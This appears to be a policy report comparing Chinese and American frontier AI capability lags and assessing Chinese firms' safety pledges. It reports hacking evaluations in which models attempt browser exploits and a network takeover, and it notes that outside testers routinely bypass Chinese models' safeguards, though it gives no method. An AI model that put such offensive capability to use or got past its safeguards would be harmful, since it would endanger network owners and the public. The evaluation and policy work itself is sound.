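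CAISI's earlier evaluations showed the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking, though they don't give a lag in months. In September 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost all of them and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, it found only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi scored 89.3% on a broad test of knowledge, just below GPT-5's 89.8%, and beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics contests. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40%, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

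Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. This seems to conflict with CAISI's figure of eight months. Epoch compared open models with closed ones, which in practice is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, so the two organisations were looking at much the same models in the same spring.

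Most of this seems to come from the rule for counting months. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the American frontier then barely moved until Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 153 on 18 November. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored about 152. The lag is counted from when an American model first reached that level, so it runs from Gemini 3 Pro in November and is five months. If K2.6 had scored 149, the lag would have run from GPT-5 in August and been more than eight months. The uncertainty in K2.6's score is larger than that three-point difference.

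Epoch's average is lower than five months because its rule is lenient. It refits the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark scores and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, its average would rise to six months. Epoch also notes that 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same data can therefore support estimates of four, six or eight months, so about six months, give or take two, is a reasonable summary for the spring of 2026.

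### How a few percent can hide half a year

Several of the best-known figures express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March and described the gap as "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

Stanford's figure comes from a leaderboard of people's preferences. Visitors to such a site type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they like better. The site turns these votes into ratings much as chess federations turn games into ratings. A lead of $d$ points means that people should prefer the higher-rated model with probability

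$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

If the leading model were rated 1,500 and its rival 1,460, people would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. The 2.7% difference between their ratings means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If the site added 1,000 points to every rating, the difference would fall to 1.6%, but people would still prefer the leader about 56% of the time.

Preference ratings also depend on what people ask. Two models that both write good wedding speeches will get similar numbers of votes for that task, even if only one can find a flaw in a web browser. Ratings do help predict which models people will want to use, and therefore how widely any weakness in their safeguards might spread. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the evaluator Arena's text ranking while costing 40% less.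 This is good evidence that K3 would find users, but much weaker evidence that the US had lost its lead.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, also reports the gap as a percentage. Its analysts put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, the Bloomberg figure was around 3%, according to China Daily.

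A percentage says nothing about time until someone also knows how fast scores are rising. The lag is roughly

$$\text{lag in months} = \frac{\text{difference in score}}{\text{points the leader gains per month}}$$

How many months a gap in scores represents depends on how fast the leading score is rising. Suppose the leader scores 90 on a test and the laggard scores 84.6, which is 6% less. The laggard is about one month behind if the leading score has been rising by five points a month, but more than five months behind if scores are near the maximum and the leading score rises by only one point a month. Epoch's 8-point gap is only about 5% of GPT-5.5's score of 158, but it corresponds to a lag of four to eight months.

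The gap Bloomberg reported fell from 15% to 3% within a year. This probably reflects real progress, though the gap on any test with a maximum score will shrink as the leading models approach that maximum.

### Public and private tests

DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested that V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models that were two months old at the time. CAISI ran different tests and got eight months. Some of its scores show where the difference comes from:

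| Test | Skill | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

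V4 Pro matches or nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics tests, so DeepSeek's claim is fair for those skills. The model is far behind in the last three rows. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish the puzzle set.

Outsiders can't check private tests for mistakes, or for a choice of skills that happens to favour American models. When CAISI published its V4 Pro results, it hadn't yet released a full description of PortBench. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in the announcement of the September 2025 evaluation that "American AI dominates". So a Chinese developer could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would publish a result that embarrassed it.

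Evaluators keep questions private because published ones stop being a good test. They end up in training data, and developers can train on very similar tasks until the score rises faster than the skill. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers train harder towards the public ones. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suspected the same of Kimi K3, writing in *Import AI 465* that its brittleness suggested Moonshot had tuned it to the benchmarks. Clark works for a competitor, but the pattern in CAISI's table is consistent with his suspicion.

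CAISI's result has support beyond its own secret test. The scores on ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI didn't write, are almost identical to those on PortBench. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to make sure it was running the model properly. One Chinese expert describes a similar pattern. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of CAICT, the state-backed institute behind the Chinese industry's safety pledge, told an interviewer that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

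It would be better if an institute that neither government controls held the private questions and let both sides inspect a sample. Until then, CAISI's joint tests with its British counterpart at least give a second government a chance to object.

### Hacking tests and Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures the lag in hacking ability, which matters more for public safety than a gap in general ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

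The lower figure comes from 70 tests of narrow skills, where GLM-5.2 was closest to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 4.3 months earlier. The lag was longer when a model had to combine many skills into one long attack. GLM-5.2 then got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 Pro and hadn't been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

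A week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the British and American AI institutes published a joint test of it, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, and K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks, so the results compare what the models could do rather than how often they refused.

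One part used ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon University benchmark. The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scored how far it got towards a working attack. The early milestones include reaching the flawed code and crashing the program. The last is running any code the attacker chooses, which in effect gives the attacker control of the target. K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 didn't reach the last milestone for any of the 41 flaws, while the top American models reached it for 20 on average.

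The other part was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 therefore closed about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and those American models on the network, but only about a sixth of the gap on exploits.

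K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The testers also called their results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot was hosting K3, they could run only some of their usual tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

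For someone worried about misuse, the single success may matter more than the average. An attacker who has the weights can run the model again and again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, ten independent attempts have a

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

chance of at least one success. Real networks are harder than this one, which had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route in. But UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it initial access.

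Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later estimate of the lag on hacking, using Epoch's hacking index. The top open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.2's successor GLM-5.3, matches the scores the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the upper end of UK AISI's range, so the narrowing that UK AISI found in 2026 may have stalled, although the two organisations use different sets of tests.

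Hacking scores may also become a poorer guide to what Chinese labs can build. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and announced that it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive hacking ability. If K3.1 Pro does badly on ExploitBench, the score will reflect that choice as well as the limits of Moonshot's skill.

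### One model, several lags

K3 also shows how much the estimated lag depends on the choice of index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated K3's lag on two indices.

K3 ranked third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither of those models was more than 37 days old when Moonshot announced K3, and the lag on this measure was between 1.2 and 1.6 months. scaling01 used early results to estimate that K3 would score 155.5 on Epoch's index. That was close to the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, which was 5.3 months older than K3, and below that of GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 4.4 months older. K3's estimated lag was therefore about six weeks on the first index and about five months on the second.

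Scaling01 trusts Epoch's index more than the Artificial Analysis index. Tasks for AI agents and fairly short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese labs are strong at both. Artificial Analysis also chooses its own weights, while Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks is similarly skewed. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

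This seems right for judging what a model can do at its best, but the Artificial Analysis index may be the better guide to everyday usefulness, which matters to a company choosing a supplier. People who conclude that the gap has closed tend to rely on rankings of that kind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* supports the point with K3's place on the Artificial Analysis index. By contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that K3's unofficial score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If that score is right, K3 was about as good as the trend predicted, and people were surprised because of its place in rankings like Artificial Analysis's.

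All these lags measure how long ago the leading models were at the level the trailing models have now reached. Defenders need a forecast of how long a Chinese lab will take to match today's best American model. Scaling01 made one for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected institutions on 7 April 2026. On Moonshot's trend, its models would match Mythos's score 8.6 months after that date, and on the trend for Chinese models as a whole, it would take 11 months. Both forecasts are longer than the backward-looking lag of five months, because Mythos was already three months old when K3 appeared and was still well ahead of it. They also fit the six to twelve months that Anthropic's founder expected. A bank with software to patch should therefore plan around these longer forecasts, but allow a wide margin, since scaling01's intervals run from under seven months to more than 14.

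Mythos also shows why comparisons of public models understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff could use a version of it from 24 February, but the public had nothing similar until Fable 5 arrived about three and a half months later, in June. Epoch gives this as a reason to think its four-month figure is too low. Chinese labs also have unreleased models, and K3 must have existed for some time before July. The true gap is wider than the public one only to the extent that American labs hold back more capability, or hold it back for longer. Scaling01 thinks they do, because the legal position of models with strong hacking or weapons-related abilities is uncertain, and suspects that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds about another month.

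### What a month is worth

A month's lead meant less when AI improved slowly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task a leading model can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and it counts a model as capable of a given length if it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. A lag of $m$ months is then equivalent to a factor of

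$$2^{m/3.6}$$

in task length. Say the leading model can handle tasks that take a person 24 hours:

| Lag | Factor in task length | Task length the laggard can handle |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 months | 1.3 | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 11 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 7.6 hours |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 5.1 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 4.2 hours |

A Chinese model that lags by four months can do a long day's work by itself, and one that lags by eight months can do a long morning's work. Scaling01 instead uses a doubling time of four months, which lowers the factor to 2 for a four-month lag and 4 for an eight-month lag.

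The conversion assumes Chinese models improve along the same curve, only later. It may overstate their abilities, because UK AISI found open models fell further behind on long attacks than on narrow tasks. It also doesn't mean the leader is 4.7 times as useful or as dangerous. A model that can work for five hours may be capable enough for many crimes.

The formula also shows that the lag in months can shrink while the gap in capability does not. If task length doubled every 7.2 months, an eight-month lag would mean a 2.2-fold difference in task length, the same as a four-month lag at METR's rate. So if Chinese labs halved their lag while AI progress doubled in speed, their models would be no closer to the leaders in the length of task they could handle. People who see the shrinking lag in months as proof that China is catching up and people who see a large and lasting American advantage could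 both be right.

### Chips, efficiency and the next gap

Some of the latest forecasts show the gap widening again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) warned on 27 November that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months, and blamed export controls, still-maturing domestic chip systems and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months is the upper end of a forecast, so it doesn't contradict the six to seven months that Barry measured for hacking. A nine-month gap would put Chinese labs slightly further behind than CAISI found them in April.

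The main argument for a wider gap is that Chinese labs have less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Buying Chinese chips would only partly solve the problem. Controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive to produce enough of them, and their software is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

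It is a little puzzling that companies with so much less computing power are only months behind. Suppose that, as methods improve, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor $g$ each year. A lab with $1/R$ of the leader's computing power would then be behind by

$$\frac{\log R}{\log g} \text{ years}$$

if it had only the same methods at the same time. With $R$ at 10 and an invented $g$ of 10, the lag is 12 months. With $g$ at 3 it is about 25 months. The measured lags are much shorter, so something else must be helping. Ten to one also overstates the disadvantage of a company as large as Alibaba, which isn't in Epoch's comparison.

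Efficiency is one likely reason Chinese labs aren't further behind. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts say American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese labs take a leaner approach that may give up some performance. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher across the seven. But scaling01 judges that K3 still needs more reasoning than American models to reach an answer. American labs can also copy efficient methods that Chinese labs publish, so efficiency probably helps Chinese labs stay close more than it helps them take the lead.

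Another answer is that following is easier than leading, because the leader has already shown which ideas work. This would help a Chinese lab stay close but not get ahead. The trend lines don't show which answer is right, since scaling01 found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but not at all on Epoch's. Computing power will also matter once the models are equally good, because a country with more chips can run more copies.

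For anyone considering a slowdown, the present lag matters less than what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask about the latter in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. They distinguish capability that Chinese labs develop with domestic chips, talent and data from capability they derive from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips or the use of American models.

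Suppose American labs are six months ahead and work at half speed for a year, making six months of progress. If Chinese labs continue at full speed, they catch up by the end of the year. But if half of Chinese progress depends on American progress and slows with it, Chinese labs make only nine months of progress, and the Americans finish the year three months ahead.

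## What Chinese firms promised in 2024 and what they reported

If the American lead is too short for the safety work that American labs want to do, any longer slowdown depends on Chinese companies keeping their word. Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments in May 2024, two more Chinese companies joined them in February 2025, and 17 signed the AIIA Commitments in December 2024. The Chinese signatories have done badly on the part of the Seoul Commitments that outsiders can check most easily. It is much harder to judge how well companies have kept the AIIA Commitments, because nobody has published results for each company.

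### The six AIIA Commitments

The AIIA has more than 1,400 member organisations, and CAICT runs its secretariat. Companies that signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) made six promises:

1. Safety teams. The company puts someone in charge of safety and sets up a team to assess risks. It defines "realistic" risk baselines, takes appropriate precautions when it releases open-source models, and manages risk throughout development and deployment.
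2. Testing. Experts attack each model to find its weaknesses before the company releases or updates it. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
3. Data protection. The company looks for poisoned training data, which someone has tampered with to change what the model learns. It also encrypts operational data and prevents its models from revealing private information or business secrets.
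4. Infrastructure security. The company monitors its hardware and software, stages simulated break-ins, and decides in advance who does what after a real one.
5. Transparency. The company discloses how it manages safety and tells the public what its models can do, where they fall short and what risks they carry.
6. Safety research. The company studies problems such as bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and shares its findings.

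The third and fourth promises matter for ordinary security, but they mostly protect the company and its customers. A lab could keep both and still release a model that helps someone make a nerve agent.

The second promise is the most relevant to catastrophic risk, but it names healthcare and law as fields to test and doesn't mention biological weapons or hacking. It also overlaps with what Chinese law already required. Companies registered 238 public chatbots and image generators with the government in 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). Registration involves testing the model against a bank of questions and giving regulators access before launch. A company that had only obeyed the law could therefore claim to have kept much of the second promise.

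The promise is even harder to interpret because *anquan* also covers political security. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to national safety standards that took effect in November 2025. China Media Project examined sample questions marketed as a supplement and partly written by a body central to drafting those standards. Some of the questions test whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power. A signatory that runs these questions is doing safety testing in the official Chinese sense, but the results would give foreigners no information about pandemic risks.

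### Who signed, and who didn't

The signatories include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, but not Moonshot. Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, MiniMax, 01.AI, Ant Group, SenseTime and iFlytek also signed, as did ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. The rest are Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom. In one widely used English translation of the list, DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Xiyu".

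By July 2025, five more companies had joined, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025): the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them is a leading developer of large models, and Moonshot still had not joined.

Moonshot's absence is a significant gap in the pledge, since the company went on to make Kimi K3. But it is weak evidence that Moonshot doesn't care about safety. Its chief executive spoke publicly in June 2024 about the possibility of a model having its own intentions. In October 2026, the company said it had deliberately weakened the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a step that neither the Seoul Commitments nor the AIIA Commitments specifically include.

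### What the Chinese text leaves out

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) overlap with the Chinese text on testing, transparency and research. They differ on three points that matter a lot for dangerous models:

| Point | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | The company defines which severe risks would be intolerable, explains how it chose the thresholds and gives specific examples | The company sets "realistic" baselines, with no duty to publish or explain them |
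| Holding a model back | The company doesn't develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risk below the threshold | No such promise |
| Safety framework | The company publishes one by the Paris summit of February 2025 | The company discloses its safety measures, with no required document and no deadline |

So the Chinese text has a weak version of the first and third points and lacks the second completely.

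Suppose a lab discovers that its new model gives a novice real help in making a dangerous virus, and that it can't fix the problem. A Seoul signatory should already have said whether it would tolerate such a risk. If it wouldn't, it has promised to withhold the model. An AIIA signatory has promised to have a team that assesses the risk, to take "appropriate" measures and to inform the public. It could arguably release the weights with a warning in the documentation without breaking these promises.

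Singer suggests that the pledge omitted red lines because they may have seemed too restrictive at a time when the Chinese government wanted AI to support the economy and was wary of looking heavy-handed after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. This is plausible, but the companies wrote the pledge with a state-backed institute, so it could also be weak because they preferred it that way.

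The Chinese text is stronger in one respect, because it includes precautions for open-source releases, while the Seoul text's only mention of weights is about protecting unreleased ones. For labs that give most of their models away, a promise about open releases is more relevant than one about theft. However, the Chinese text's phrase "appropriate safety measures" could mean almost anything.

The Seoul text has loopholes too. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. They may also withhold commercially sensitive information if publishing it would do them disproportionate harm.

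The definition of frontier AI leaves a loophole because it covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A lab that trails by six months could argue that it has no frontier models and therefore nothing to hold back. That argument weakens as the gap closes, which slightly supports the view that closeness makes engagement more useful. But a lab could also escape its promises by staying slightly behind, even when its models are far more dangerous than any that existed when it signed.

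### Who has met the Seoul Commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul Commitments at the summit. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported that the British government added MiniMax, 01.AI, Nvidia and the American start-up Magic to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. That brought the total to 20, including three Chinese companies, all of which had also signed the AIIA Commitments.

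The evaluator METR keeps a list of which signatories have published a safety framework. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed the following:

| Home of signatories | Signed | Published a framework | Published something less | Published nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| North America and Europe | 13 | 10 | IBM | Inflection AI, Mistral AI |
| South Korea and the UAE | 4 | 2 | Samsung | Technology Innovation Institute |
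| China | 3 | 0 | None | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. If those two count as failures, eight of the 20 signatories had failed. If nationality had nothing to do with it, the chance that all three Chinese companies would be among the eight is

$$\frac{8}{20} \times \frac{7}{19} \times \frac{6}{18} \approx 0.05$$

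or about 5%. So the Chinese result is probably not a coincidence, but three companies are too few to show what caused it. Mistral and Inflection are also far smaller than Google or Microsoft, and a small company may find a framework harder to produce. On the other hand, Cohere and Magic are small and managed it.

Some American companies also had a head start. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and a developer first tried one that September, eight months before the Seoul summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the deadline, which excuses them for missing it but doesn't explain why they still had published no policy ten months later. Nvidia and Magic joined the same day as they did, and both appear on METR's list of published policies.

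The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has released conflicting accounts of whether Zhipu has published a safety framework. In its answers to the institute's questionnaire, released in July 2025, Zhipu chose the option that it had published its framework and was still putting it into practice (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) repeated this in November. But the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, finds that Zhipu has no published framework.

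The later finding is almost certainly right, since METR couldn't find a Zhipu framework either. The November table probably repeated the questionnaire, as it did explicitly for Anthropic and xAI. Zhipu may still have written a framework that is unpublished or hard to find.

Another of Zhipu's answers may help explain this. The company said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) safe and controllable, but preferred not to release the plan because its models hadn't reached that level. A company that reasons this way may well put off keeping the Seoul promises until its models are more powerful.

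A fair comparison also has to consider what the Western frameworks contain, because publishing a framework under the Seoul Commitments is easier than holding back a dangerous model when a competitor won't. According to the Future of Life Institute, by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their red lines. Some of the new conditions depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach, but its promise not to deploy an intolerably risky model has no exception for companies that are falling behind competitors.

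xAI is an even clearer case. It has published a framework, so it counts as a success in METR's list. But the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connects xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models, which is the connection the Seoul Commitments were meant to create.

Ten of the 13 Western signatories have therefore done what a tracker can easily check, but several of them have backed away from the most demanding promise. The Chinese signatories have done less, but the two groups don't divide into companies that keep their word and companies that don't. The better Western record is also partly due to American and European law, since leading American developers updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

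### Reports without company names

The AIIA Commitments had no deadline, but CAICT asked the signatories to send details of how they were carrying out the pledge by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to test models. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT also pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks and encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk. These requests covered some of what the Seoul Commitments required, but CAICT wanted the material to compile best practices, and the companies didn't have to publish anything themselves.

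The public result appeared in July 2025 on a website run by CAICT and the AIIA. It consists of short summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the six promises. In its special edition that summer, Concordia AI called the summaries fairly generic and said they gave little detail about individual companies.

Summaries that don't say which companies do what are nearly useless for judging whether a particular lab has kept its promises. For example, a summary might say that companies test models for dangerous knowledge before release. That would be accurate if all 17 original signatories did so, but also if only two did and the other 15 tested only for banned political content. A reader could learn from the summary what good practice looks like, but not which companies follow it.

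It's also unclear whether anyone checked what the companies sent in. The pledge invites oversight by "all stakeholders" but assigns it to no one and has no binding enforcement. CAICT is in the best position to check, because it collected the reports and tests Chinese models. But CAICT led the pledge and wants it to look successful, so it isn't very independent. It has historically published its test results without naming the companies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* adds that the results CAICT published during 2025 covered only made-up answers and the security of coding models.

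The Seoul signatories have no official inspector either, but they promised to publish a particular kind of document by a particular date, so METR can check who has done it. The AIIA pledge gives outsiders very little evidence for judging whether a signatory has kept it. The pledge might still have changed what happens inside some of the companies, since collecting best practices can help a safety team that doesn't know where to start.

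### The July 2025 version

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT released a revised text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government research institute. The framework keeps the first five promises, rewrites the sixth and adds a seventh.

Under the new sixth promise, companies assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and try to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". This comes closer to the dangers that the Seoul Commitments address, and it would make it harder to justify releasing the virus-making model with only a warning. At the same session, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the text doesn't define the high-risk scenarios. The revision also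 removed the references to agents and robots and the phrase about "uncontrollable elements", which arguably makes it weaker on loss of control than the earlier version.

The seventh promise is to take part in international discussions of AI safety and to share experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. It also covers public education and training in AI skills. It may be the most useful promise in either version for a foreign institute that wants to compare testing methods with a Chinese lab, because the institute can present its invitation as a chance to do something Chinese industry has publicly endorsed.

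The revision also suggests who the intended readers were. The English text describes voluntary commitments as a way to gain the trust of "the international community", but the Chinese text has *shehui xinren*, the trust of society or the public. The difference is small and may only reflect loose translation, but it fits Colville's suspicion that official Chinese safety documents are partly written to win trust abroad.

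The new version still has no published thresholds, no promise to hold back a model and no duty to publish a safety framework.

### Was DeepSeek absent?

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, October 2025) described DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments in July. This sounded bad because DeepSeek was the best-known Chinese lab and had signed the first round ten months before the article. A reader commented that the article was "highly misleading", arguing that the July document was only a plan for follow-up work, so companies naturally hadn't signed it yet, and that DeepSeek and others had just reported how they had carried out the original promises.

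CAICT's announcement of the July version names the institutions that released the text but doesn't list any company as a signatory. The text presents the members of CnAISDA as launching the commitments, and CnAISDA's founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks. We can't infer anything about DeepSeek from its absence from such a list, because Alibaba and Tencent are missing too.

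The new website supports the same conclusion. Concordia AI described the five additional companies as joining the original 17, which include DeepSeek. It is unclear whether the original signatories separately agreed to the revised wording, but there is no sign that DeepSeek withdrew or refused. Elmgren and colleagues may have seen a list of the companies that signed at the conference, but they don't name them in their article.

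The July document is a list of promises, most of them copied from the December version. The closest thing to a work plan is in CAICT's announcement, where CAICT said it would work with the signatory companies on disclosure and testing. That is probably why the reader mistook the July document for a work plan.

The claim that DeepSeek reported on its conduct is harder to judge. The website summarises practices for six promises, not seven, so the reports seem to concern the December pledge. DeepSeek may well have contributed, but the summaries give little detail about individual companies, so they don't show what DeepSeek told CAICT or whether it was true.

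DeepSeek signed the first pledge, and nobody has shown that it stayed out of the second, so calling it "conspicuously absent" was too harsh. Elmgren and colleagues were right on the more important point that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them.

### Pledges and tests in 2026

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of AIIA-led commitments on AI agents. This may have partly made up for the July omission, though Concordia AI mentions the pledge only in passing and doesn't name the companies.

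The AIIA also held a plenary meeting that month. According to SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards, Yu named stronger industry self-discipline as one of the alliance's five priorities for the year. The alliance presented six headline research results at the meeting, including work on agents in the insurance industry. None was the disclosure that CAICT had promised in July 2025 on how companies were carrying out the safety commitments.

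CAICT made more progress on testing. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which the AIIA presented at the meeting, covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, none of which the AIIA Commitments ask companies to test for by name. The newsletter ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes CAICT's tests as the most regularly updated of three Chinese evaluations, partly because the AIIA recruits companies to take part. But the first results of 2026 covered agents that run on people's devices, and the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. Naming the companies in the results would probably strengthen the pledge more than another round of signatures, because outsiders could then compare what a company promised with how its models behave.

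Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, whose cloud business signed the AIIA promises in 2024, has a new safety department. This fits the first promise, but the department came almost two years after the signature, and a company of ByteDance's size has many other reasons to set one up.

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is much better evidence, because anyone can read it. It covers most of the first promise, including a process for assessing risks and precautions for open-weight releases. It also goes further than anything DeepSeek signed, because it requires a safety margin before DeepSeek releases its most capable weights. That requirement is fairly close to the promise to hold back dangerous models in the Seoul Commitments, which DeepSeek never signed. Zhipu did sign them, but it still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute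 last checked in June. A comparison of so few companies can't prove much, but signing seems to be a poor predictor of which Chinese labs will publish rules that outsiders can hold them to.

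## Chinese developers' safety practice as outsiders measure it

Outsiders who attack the safeguards of Chinese models usually bypass them. American government testers bypassed the safeguards of DeepSeek's models in 2025, and other researchers did so with DeepSeek in May 2026 and Moonshot's Kimi that September. The most thorough recent test, of a DeepSeek model in November 2026, found that its safety had improved substantially but it was still weak against determined attackers.

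### Content control and catastrophic risk

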